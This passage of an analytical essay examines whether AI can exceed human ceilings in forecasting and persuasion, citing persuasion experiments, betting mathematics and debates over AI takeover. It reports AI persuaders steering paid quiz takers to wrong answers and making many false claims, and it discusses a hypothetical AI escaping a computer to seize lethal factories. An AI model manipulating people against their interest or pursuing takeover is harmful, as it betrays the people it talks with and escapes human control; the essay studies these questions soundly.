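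Scott Alexander replied in August 2026 on Astral Codex Ten, where he gave about a 70% chance that AI would become far better than the best human forecasters. His main objection is that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict. They cap salaries and share out new talent to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. He suggests that the odds might be only 90 to 10 even when the best team plays the worst, while a geopolitical question such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month can be 99 to 1 or more.

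Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection. They recalculated the errors for games between a team that had won at least nine of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least nine. The error from using only the average rose to 15.1 points, but the Las Vegas market's error was 13.2 and the formula's was 13.5, so the market's advantage over the formula remained small. The test is weaker than it sounds, because many of these games were fairly even. If a team with nine wins hosts one with seven, the formula gives the home team only a 64% chance of winning.

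The films answer Alexander better, because nobody tries to make their revenues equal. A formula using the numbers of screens and searches reduced the error from 1.90 to 0.69, and the market reduced it only to 0.65. Alexander replies that the formula already included the facts that distinguish an obscure film from a blockbuster, and that a 6% improvement on a logarithmic scale is fairly good. The improvement is still small in dollars, because an error of 0.69 means being wrong by a factor of 2.0 and an error of 0.65 means being wrong by a factor of 1.9.

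He has a stronger case on football. A formula using the teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and using the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much. (He calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.) Measured by squared error, the formula removed 11% of the error that remained when using only the average, and the market removed 16%. The market's improvement over the formula therefore looks small compared with the total error, but larger compared with the formula's improvement over the average.

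Alexander also compares skilled forecasters with someone who says 50% every time. In sport, the markets' Brier score was better by about 0.04. On Metaculus, where many questions are geopolitical, the professionals' score was better by 0.13. A limit calculated from sport therefore can't apply to geopolitics, because professionals have already passed it.

This shows that the Metaculus questions are easier than football games, but it doesn't show that professionals have much left to gain. If only 20% of the events happened, for example, someone who always said 20% would beat the person who always said 50% by 0.09 without knowing anything about politics. It would be more useful to compare professionals with a simple formula on the same geopolitical questions, as Goel and colleagues did for sport.

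### Why share prices are hard to predict

In financial markets, traders remove predictable gains. If investors could reliably foresee that a share would rise by 10% next week, they would buy it today, and the price would rise at once. Later movements would then come mostly from unexpected news. Goel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prediction markets. If a poll regularly beat the market, traders could profit by following the poll until the advantage disappeared.

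Even if nobody can beat market prices, the events behind them may still be predictable. Suppose everyone knows exactly what a company will earn next year. Nobody can make money from that knowledge because the share price already reflects it. Beating the price is therefore a much harder test than predicting the profits.

A market price reflects only what traders have learned and acted on, so an AI system that found an important document first could profit from it. As more traders used similar systems, prices would become more accurate and this advantage would shrink. An AI system could then do no better than the market, even if AI had made the market's forecasts much more accurate than when only people traded.

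### Three guesses at the highest possible score

Alexander tries to estimate the ceiling using a scale based on Metaculus scores. A forecaster who always says 50% scores about −20, the average person 0, the best AI forecasting systems about 30, and professional forecasters about 35. A perfect score is about 100. He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, about how good AI forecasting might get.

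For his first anchor, he assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as markets improved on the simple formulas of Goel and colleagues. He converts that 3% to 6% advantage to his scale and gets a highest score of 56. There is no particular reason for the two advances to be the same size, and an improvement that large could be impossible or could leave AI far below the ceiling.

The second anchor is Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters whose own published record suggests a score of about 50, which is 15 points above professionals. If AI beats Samotsvety by the same margin, it reaches 65. But Alexander reports that a reviewer thought 40 was more realistic for the team in messier conditions. That would cut the team's lead over professionals to 5 points, and the same reasoning would give AI only 45, which is less than the team's own estimate of its current score.

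The third anchor comes from chess. Alexander puts the handicap at which people can match programs at three pawns, after rounding up, and treats this as three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He applies the same multiple to the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals and gets about 85. This estimate depends heavily on Samotsvety's score, because adding three times the gap to that score gives 95 if the team is at 50 but only 55 if it is at 40.

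A more basic problem is that choosing a chess move involves no irreducible error, so the chess anchor can't show how much of an election depends on chance. Alexander presents the anchors as guesses and warns that his arithmetic relied increasingly on AI.

### What an average forecast of 54% would mean

To illustrate these scores, Alexander imagines an event that will happen but that a market prices at 50%. He estimates that AI systems scoring 56, 65 and 85 would on average give the event a 54%, 56% and 62% chance, respectively.

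An average of 54% may sound like a trivial improvement, but the system would rarely say exactly 54%. Alexander does not explain how he calculated his figures, and the following calculation is not his. Suppose a calibrated forecaster looks at many questions priced at 50%. On half of them her forecast is above the price by an amount d, and on the other half it is below by the same amount. Because she is calibrated, the events she rates higher make up a share 0.5 + d of those that happen. Her average forecast for events that happen is therefore

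(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d²

An average of 54% requires 2d² = 0.04, so d is about 0.14. The perfect forecaster would typically say 64% or 36% where the market said 50%. Her expected Brier score would be 0.25 − d² = 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the market. The table gives the equivalent figures for all three anchors.

| Anchor | Score | Average forecast for events that happen | Typical distance from the price | Reduction in RMSE |
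|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula to market | 56 | 54% | 14 points | 4% |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 17 points | 6% |
| People to chess programs | 85 | 62% | 24 points | 13% |

A forecaster could also reach an average of 54% by knowing the answer for certain on 8% of the questions and agreeing with the market on the rest. Either forecaster would be valuable to a trader. The first could buy contracts for 50 cents that were worth 64 cents on average.

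The last column shows that Reeves and Alexander disagree less than they seem to. The first anchor amounts to a 4% reduction in RMSE. Reeves calls gains of 3% to 6% razor-thin, while Alexander is excited by the prospect of a 54% average. If AI improved by that much, both could be right. They would disagree about the facts only if AI's gains were much larger, as on the third anchor.

The table also suggests that the scores of 56, 65 and 85 are misleading, because 85 out of 100 sounds nearly perfect. A forecaster who knew every outcome would average 100% on events that happen, and 62% is only about a quarter of the way from 50% to 100%. Alexander says that placing perfection at 100 was partly coincidence and partly generous rounding.

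Gains of this size are hard to detect. If questions were independent and all priced at 50%, the expected gap at the first anchor would reach twice its standard error after about 180 questions. At the third anchor, it would take about 50. It would take more questions in a tournament with many prices close to 0 or 100%.

### Where human forecasters go wrong

Studying people's mistakes is another way to judge how much they could improve. In 2021, Ville Satopää and colleagues published a model of forecasting that separates bias, information and noise. A forecaster who overestimates the probability of every event by 10 percentage points has a bias. One whose forecasts depend on her mood adds noise. One who never follows the news lacks information, so her forecasts hardly distinguish events that will happen from events that won't.

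They applied the model to forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training people, putting them in teams and selecting superforecasters all improved accuracy, and reducing noise was an important part of the improvement in each case.

A program that always gives the same answer to the same question has less of an advantage over a team than over one inconsistent expert, because averaging the team's forecasts also removes noise. To beat a good team by a wide margin, AI would probably have to use more information or correct a bias that the whole team shares.

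Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters did as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Since the ordinary forecasters had about eight more months of news, much of their error at 60 days must have been reducible, even though nobody knew the true probability of any event.

That result shows how far ordinary forecasters were from the ceiling, but not how far superforecasters were. Researchers could compare AI with professionals in the same way. If AI forecasts made 120 days ahead were as accurate as the professionals' forecasts of the same events 60 days ahead, the professionals would have failed to use some of the information available to them.

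## Persuasion

Persuaders try to change outcomes, unlike forecasters, who try to predict outcomes they can't affect. The limit on persuasion is therefore how far the best possible message could move a listener. In their second test case, persuading people to act against their own self-interest, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that trained people are already close to that limit.

Suppose 30% of people would sign a petition without hearing any argument for it, and the best possible conversation would raise this to 50%. The persuasion ceiling is then 20 percentage points. For a forecaster who knows only these rates, the irreducible error in predicting whether someone signs is 0.21 without the conversation and 0.25 with it, so the conversation makes people harder to predict. People who are equally predictable can also differ in how easily they are persuaded. A listener who will never change her mind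 and one who always agrees with the last speaker are both perfectly predictable, but only the second can be persuaded.

The best argument for calling the limit irreducible error is that people respond differently to the same message for reasons that no speaker can see or affect. Suppose half the listeners would sign only if told that a plan was cheap, and the other half only if told that it was fair. A speaker who has time for one argument and can't tell the listeners apart will persuade at most half of them. This shortfall, like a forecaster's error floor, depends on the information she has, and it would disappear if she could first ask each listener what mattered to them.

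It would also disappear if she had time to make both arguments, even if she learned nothing about her listeners. More speaking time would not lower a forecaster's error floor. "Irreducible error" is therefore a misleading name for the limit on persuasion, and "persuasion ceiling" is clearer.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell listeners which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

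The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The researchers held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and hired 87 of the best. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose which proposals to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their earlier conversations. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

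| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the coaching experiment alone, and the others come from all three experiments combined. Before coaching, the debaters trailed the AI systems in their own experiment by 6.0 points.

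AI scored at least four points higher than the human persuaders. Without that result, an observer could reasonably have concluded that skill and training had almost reached their limit. The debaters beat the best online workers by only about one point. Coaching added about one more, too little to rule out luck, and the standard deviation among persuaders of the same type was only about 0.7 points. AI's lead supports the AI Futures Project's warning against inferring a ceiling from the best human performance so far.

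In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude gave about 21p more than the control group.

AI has only recently become more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier studies disagreed about which was more persuasive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the meta-analysis pooled seven studies and found the two about equal on average.

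### Where the advantage came from

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the coached debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write at about the debaters' length and speed, their estimated lead over the debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

At equal length and speed, then, AI was no more persuasive than the champions, which fits the view that good debaters' arguments are hard to improve on. But the contest overall resembled chess, where people fall behind because they can't work fast enough. The experiment's rules also slowed people down, because nobody could paste text and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with prepared paragraphs might do better.

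Longer replies contain more claims. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed versions made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. If the claims caused the whole 4.2-point gap between the unrestricted and slowed systems, each doubling of the number of claims added roughly 2.6 points.

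Nobody knows why more claims would help. A speaker who makes many arguments is more likely to make one that matters to a particular listener, as in the petition example. Listeners may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already tested what makes AI persuasive. The study assigned 76,977 people in Britain to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The table shows how much various changes added to the shift in opinion.

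| Change | Added shift, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9–3.6 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

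To choose among possible replies, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change the listener's opinion most. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively after pretraining.

The small effect of personal information is surprising, because many people fear that AI will use such information to persuade them. It may matter less which argument would work best on a listener when a model can make 25 of them. The result covers only political opinions, and the personal information was mostly basic, such as age, party and the listener's own explanation of their view. Access to someone's private messages might help a fraudster much more.

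### Accuracy and lasting effects

AI systems made many false claims. In the 2025 study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% when they gave it other instructions.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and listeners' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

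Most of the effect fades within months. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their listeners again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. When people from the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not registered these follow-up analyses in advance.

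### Whether anyone acted against their own interest

A donation from a £1 bonus is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They had already discounted a similar test with a £20 bonus. Someone who learns that a small gift can pay for a child's vaccine and then gives 20p may be acting on values she already had.

Changing a political opinion is even weaker evidence, because the listener gives up nothing by doing so. Changing a vote is slightly stronger evidence. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that, after talking to a chatbot that supported a candidate, about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States changed how they said they would vote. But a voter who switches may think the new choice is better for her or for the country, and she may be right.

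The closest test is a quiz described in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers, so following bad advice cost them money. They also paid human persuaders for steering quiz takers to an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude, so it fell almost twice as far with Claude.

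Quiz takers who followed this advice unknowingly acted against their own interest. This should count as a case of harmful persuasion, since most victims of fraud also believe they are making a good decision. However, the stakes were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, while the prediction is about trained people. The experiments with trained persuaders did not ask anyone to do something clearly harmful to themselves. No published experiment has yet both used trained persuaders and had them urge people to act against their own interest.

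A better test would have AI compete with experienced salespeople to talk people into swapping £50 for a lottery ticket worth £10 on average. The researchers could return the money afterwards. The salespeople should be allowed to work as a team and paste in prepared text, as real fraudsters can. Records of actual fraud would also help if they showed how often human and AI fraudsters succeeded with similar targets. The prediction would be wrong if AI succeeded much more often than humans in such tests.

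The prediction as worded therefore remains untested, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker than it did in 2025. If trained people were generally close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, AI should not have beaten champions and professionals so clearly at changing opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right if self-interest makes people much harder to persuade, but they would need evidence that it does. Their critics have a stronger case on persuasion than on forecasting.

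### Paid listeners and scarce attention

Sceptics accept that AI is persuasive in experiments but doubt that this will matter much elsewhere. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, but campaigners usually can't. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a useful saving but hardly a revolutionary one.

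Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds almost none. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand voters targeted.

When few people reply, a large difference in persuasive skill can have little effect on the average result. If 1.7% of contacted voters reply and AI shifts each of them by 13 points, the average shift among everyone contacted is 0.22 points. If a human debater shifts each of them by 8 points, the average is 0.14 points. AI is much more persuasive in each conversation, but no pollster could detect the difference between these averages.

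Tadepalli's other evidence is less convincing. He notes that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and most advertisements are one-way messages, which the 2025 study found less persuasive than conversations.

People also seek out conversations with AI. Hundreds of millions use chatbots every week, some of them to discuss politics, so a company that controls a popular chatbot already has their attention. Even in the 2025 experiments, where people could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, they continued for seven on average. They may not have started without payment, and the sceptics are probably right that AI won't soon sway large numbers of people who don't want to talk to it. But although scarce attention limits how many people AI can reach, it doesn't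 show that AI is already almost as persuasive as it can be with those who do listen.

### How far away the ceiling might be

The experiments show that skilled people were below the ceiling for short text conversations with strangers, but not how far below, because AI's result of about 13 points is only a minimum for that ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that combining the most persuasive features they had tested would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Their estimate is also a minimum, because nobody has tested every possible message.

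Some theories hold that people have hard psychological limits on how far anyone can persuade them. In 2026 experiments, 48% of listeners who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The other 52% might have needed a better argument, or perhaps no argument would have persuaded them. Researchers can't try every argument on the same person, because each attempt changes the listener.

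If newer models stopped becoming more persuasive, that could indicate a ceiling, but perhaps only for 14-minute chats. People can read only so much in that time, so longer or repeated conversations might persuade them further. But repetition can also make people more resistant. In the quiz experiment, Claude's advantage over human persuaders fell from about 13 points on the first question to about four on the tenth, mainly because people became less willing to accept its wrong answers. An AI system that repeatedly tries to talk someone into harmful choices may therefore face a lower ceiling than one that gives good advice.

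## What a ceiling on prediction does and does not limit

People usually want forecasts to help them reach other goals, such as making money, keeping a house warm or winning an election. These goals depend on accuracy to very different degrees. Someone whose forecasts are as accurate as possible may still be able to do much better at all of them.

### How small advantages add up

Suppose a prediction market prices many unrelated events at 50%, and a trader knows which side of each bet has a 55% chance of winning. Her expected Brier score is 0.2475, only 1% better than the market's 0.25. If she stakes the same amount each time at even odds, she is ahead about half the time after ten bets, 82% of the time after 100, and more than 99.9% of the time after 1,000.

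Her expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. After ten bets she expects to be one stake ahead, with a standard deviation of about three stakes. After 1,000 bets she expects to be 100 stakes ahead, with a standard deviation of about 31. Libratus's small average gain at poker added up in the same way.

She can make much more by reinvesting her winnings. If she stakes a fraction f of her money on each bet, a win multiplies her money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so her long-run growth rate per bet is

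g = 0.55 ln(1 + f) + 0.45 ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, which means

0.55/(1 + f) = 0.45/(1 − f)

and therefore f = 0.1. For any even-odds bet with a probability p of winning, the best stake is 2p − 1. Gamblers call this the Kelly stake, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published the idea in 1956. Here it gives a growth rate of 0.5% a bet, so 1,000 independent bets typically multiply her money by about 150, before fees and any effect of her bets on the price.

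| Share of her money staked on each bet | Growth rate per bet | Typical value of $100 after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | $4,300 |
| 10% | 0.50% | $15,000 |
| 20% | −0.01% | $87 |
| 30% | −1.6% | less than a cent |

Her forecasts are equally good in every row, so her profit depends as much on how she bets as on how well she predicts. Even with the best stake, she has about a 6% chance of losing money overall. Recovering from a 10% loss takes an 11% gain, so she needs at least 526 wins in 1,000 to make a profit.

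The growth rate of 0.5% is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true 55% and the market's 50%, which is the market's reducible error under log loss. If a market price had no reducible error, nobody could expect to grow their money by betting against it. Halving the trader's advantage, so that she was right 52.5% of the time, would cut her growth rate to a quarter, and 1,000 bets would typically multiply her money by only 3.5.

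### Why the money stops growing

The trader gets the 150-fold gain only if she can always find another independent bet at the same price. A thousand bets on local elections may all depend on the same polling error, so they would behave more like a handful of independent bets. A 5% fee on each stake would also halve her expected gain, which would again cut the growth rate to about a quarter.

Her own trading also moves the price. Suppose contracts in one market are worth 55 cents, and spending $2,000 on them pushes the price steadily from 50 cents to 55. She pays 52.5 cents on average, so she expects to make about $95. Having more money wouldn't increase her profit in that market, because beyond 55 cents she would be paying more than the contracts are worth.

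*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of Preseen told Scott Alexander his AI system had turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. That is nearly 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks. Another seven months at the same rate would have produced more than $100 billion. The founder said this was impossible because his system had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and others with similar systems were beginning to compete for the rest.

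The figure comes from the founder, and people are more likely to hear about a trader who made a fortune than about one who lost $35. If 65,000 people each started with $35 and repeatedly bet all their money on a fair coin toss, doubling it with each win, about one would win 16 times in a row and end up with over $2 million. Luck alone probably doesn't explain Preseen's result, since its system also came third in the spring Metaculus Cup and first in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance. But its best run probably overstates what its skill would usually earn.

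The profits also don't show that the system forecasts better than the best people. Alexander points out that plenty of people can beat prediction markets, but they may spend hours finding a mispriced contract and hours more working out its value. They can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A program can do the same work in hundreds of markets every week, so it can earn far more than an equally accurate person.

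Small advantages are worth much less to someone who makes only one decision. A bank that judges thousands of loans slightly better than its rivals will almost certainly profit from it. A president who decides once whether to go to war, and whose chance of choosing correctly rises from 50% to 55%, has only a 1 in 20 chance of getting a better result because of it.

### What a cheap forecast is worth

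An AI forecast can be valuable because it is cheap, even if it is no more accurate than a person's. One $20,000 report from a team of human superforecasters costs as much as 2,500 AI forecasts at $8 each. If knowing next month's likely demand would save a shop $100, the owner would not hire the team but might well pay for the AI forecast.

Hiring superforecasters also takes effort. Alexander describes having to find them, agree on exactly what the question means, wait weeks for an answer and then convince colleagues to take it seriously, so only a few institutions use them, and only for very important questions. He expects businesses to ask AI systems how much a new product will earn, and political consultants to ask how each possible ad would affect a candidate's chances. The second use is riskier because it involves the conditional and causal questions on which AI has been least reliable.

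Someone also has to act on the forecast. Alexander asked two AI systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty, and he did not give up hope, because he thought the systems had little track record on events this unusual and AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. He may be right, but he admits it looks bad to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously challenge his views. He also doubts that better forecasts will change policy much, because governments already do many things that no expert supports.

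Speed is valuable even in tasks that don't require fast reactions. Forecasting an election doesn't require them, but a system that can research thousands of questions a day is far more useful than one that can research ten. Speed also mattered in the persuasion experiments, where AI's lead over champion debaters disappeared when researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate the value of speed in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They accept that people are slow but consider this irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

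### Control in place of prediction

People who can keep correcting a system need to predict it only as far ahead as their corrections take to work. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast by measuring the temperature and turning the heater on when the room gets too cold. A sudden frost makes no difference if the heater is powerful and fast enough. But if the heating takes six hours to have an effect, the room will be cold for hours before it recovers, and a forecast for the next six hours would help.

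Frequent corrections can also replace extreme precision. In the simplified pinball game, errors grow about fivefold with each bounce. Suppose a machine could use a magnet after every bounce to bring the ball back to within a millimetre of its intended path. The error would grow to about 5 mm by the next bounce, when it would be corrected again. The machine could keep the ball on course indefinitely with measurements no finer than a millimetre.

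A human pinball player can't change the ball's path while it bounces between the disks, but she can correct it whenever the ball returns to the flippers. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that an AI player could beat people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Either would raise its score without better long-range prediction.

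The same page describes the weather as partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, but only if people adjust their actions every day as new errors grow. One commenter on an essay by Heninger and Johnson argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect. Another replied that nobody can control a system beyond their ability to predict it. The reply is correct about each push, since a push in an unknown direction is useless. But a controller who can keep measuring and pushing needs only a series of short forecasts, rather than the one long forecast needed by someone who cannot intervene.

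An AI system could manipulate someone without simulating their brain. A salesperson watches how her customer reacts and changes her approach, and an AI system can do the same in a long conversation. Chaos might still rule out one method of persuasion, which is to test messages on a simulated copy of the person's brain. AI Impacts suggests that even a superintelligence could not do this reliably, because chaos among the neurons might make the copy behave differently from the original within about a second.

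### Choosing plans that don't need forecasts

AI Impacts describes a story about a dangerous AI with extraordinary foresight, and calls it ridiculous because chaos would make some step unpredictable to any intelligence. In the story, an AI locked in a computer says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice. This sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to understand, which ends with the AI gaining factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on such a plan.

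One commenter on the essay by Heninger and Johnson argued that a well-behaved AI asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that did not require predicting the unpredictable. Another pointed out that people deal with the weather partly by preparing for whatever happens. For example, a farmer who can't predict next summer's rainfall can build a reservoir.

Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 70% chance of working. The whole plan has less than a 3% chance of success. If the planner prepares three independent ways of completing each step, each with the same 70% chance, the plan's chance of success rises to 76%, although she is no better at predicting which of them will work. Preparing the alternatives takes money and labour, so an agent with more of both can succeed more often with the same forecasts.

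Rivals make this harder. They can block several routes at once, so the alternatives may fail together. A commenter on the same essay observed that people who watch a system closely and can react quickly can undo a small push without being as intelligent as whoever made it. Rivals can also base some choices on random numbers, which an opponent cannot predict. A company planning a factory that will take five years to build therefore still has to guess what its competitors will do in that time, and it can't easily move the factory if it guesses wrong.

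A ceiling on prediction is most restrictive when actions are slow, hard to reverse, and actively opposed by other people. These conditions are all present when starting a war but mostly absent when running a warehouse.

### Whether AI's advantage shrinks over long horizons

If forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they reach, intelligence may matter less for long-term strategy than for everyday work. Barak and Edelman made this argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), in response to the fear that AI would defeat humanity through long-term plans too clever for people to follow. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, but doubt it would gain a similar advantage in leading a company or country.

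Some argue that sophisticated forecasts beat simple ones by a wide margin over short periods, but that errors grow with time until no forecast is better than a rule of thumb. They cite Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or hopelessly hard and concentrate on those in between, where effort makes the most difference.

The Brier score makes the decline steep. Suppose the best forecaster's probabilities are typically 30 percentage points away from 50% for events next month, but only 3 points away for events in ten years. Compared with always saying 50%, her expected score is better by 0.09 for next month's events and by 0.0009 for those in ten years. A tenfold drop in her probabilities' distance from 50% reduces her advantage a hundredfold.

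Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. In one, a human chief executive works with AI engineers and advisers. AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to win customers, and the human could check the reasoning and measure the result. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody could explain or judge for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt a board would trust it. They expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, because both firms would have the same AI help with short-term work.

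They also argue that long-term strategy is hard for AI to learn. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of 100-step attempts will avoid dead ends, but fewer than 1% of 500-step attempts will. A program that learns only from successful attempts would therefore have little to learn from. In chess, the program can return to an earlier position and try again, but a company can't return the real world to an earlier state.

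Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists 1.0, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. The chief executives nevertheless earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

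The Swedish figures are weak evidence for the conclusion drawn from them. Leaders may also need charm, contacts or a tolerance for risk, and companies that look for these qualities will often have to accept a lower test score. The scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest. This could mean that intelligence helps more in complicated organizations, or that large companies attract cleverer applicants. The jobs also may not differ clearly in time horizon. A reader of the essay objected that mathematicians can pursue one programme for decades, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter.

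AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence helps less as a system becomes less predictable, but points out that finding the best rules of thumb, and learning when to use them, can still be difficult. It concludes that Barak and Edelman have shown that AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero. People are also bad at many things that don't involve unpredictability.

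Another difficulty is that short-term advantages accumulate. A company whose better engineering and pricing let it grow 5% a year faster than a rival that starts at the same size will be about 2.7 times as large after 20 years, even if neither can predict more than a year ahead. Barak and Edelman could reply that their human-led firm would have the same AI engineers and grow just as fast. That is true if its chief executive rarely slows them down. If she takes a day to approve work that AI finishes in minutes, the other firm could still grow faster, although the delay might also prevent expensive mistakes.

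### What a forecasting ceiling would imply for other skills

If AI levelled off at the accuracy of the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor would see this as typical of real-world tasks, and Alexander would take it as a sign that they might be right about other skills. Reeves would consider it an exception and infer little from it about AI's eventual impact.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander calls forecasting a great test case because it is a messy skill that draws on all of people's higher mental abilities. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, he thinks that level may be special and that Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If AI far surpasses the best forecasters, he thinks people should worry that it will do the same in other skills.

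AI pulling far ahead of people in forecasting would be more informative about whether people are near the ceiling in most real-world tasks than AI leveling off would be. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that people are near the ceiling in most real-world tasks, a 40% chance that they are near it in forecasting but few other tasks, and a 40% chance that they are far from it in both. If AI forecasting permanently levels off near human level because it has reached the ceiling, that rules out the last possibility and raises the chance that people are near the ceiling in most tasks from 20% to 33%. If AI pulls far ahead, that chance falls to zero.

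Reeves presumably starts from different probabilities, since he writes on AGI Friday that chess, mathematics and programming show where AI is heading. Someone who started with a 90% chance that the ceiling was low in forecasting but in few other tasks, and a 5% chance of each alternative, would learn little from a levelling off. It would raise the chance that people were near the ceiling in most tasks only from 5% to 5.3%. Reeves tentatively accepts persuasion as a more meaningful test, though in July 2026 he did not believe that AI was already superhuman at it.

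Whether a plateau in one skill suggests a plateau in another depends on whether both are limited for the same reason. Chance can limit election forecasts, but it can't prevent anyone from finding a valid proof. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that people had stalled at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Anyone who took that long stall as evidence of irreducible error would have been badly wrong. The 40% reflects the best computer methods researchers had devised, so even people with good tools were far from the ceiling.

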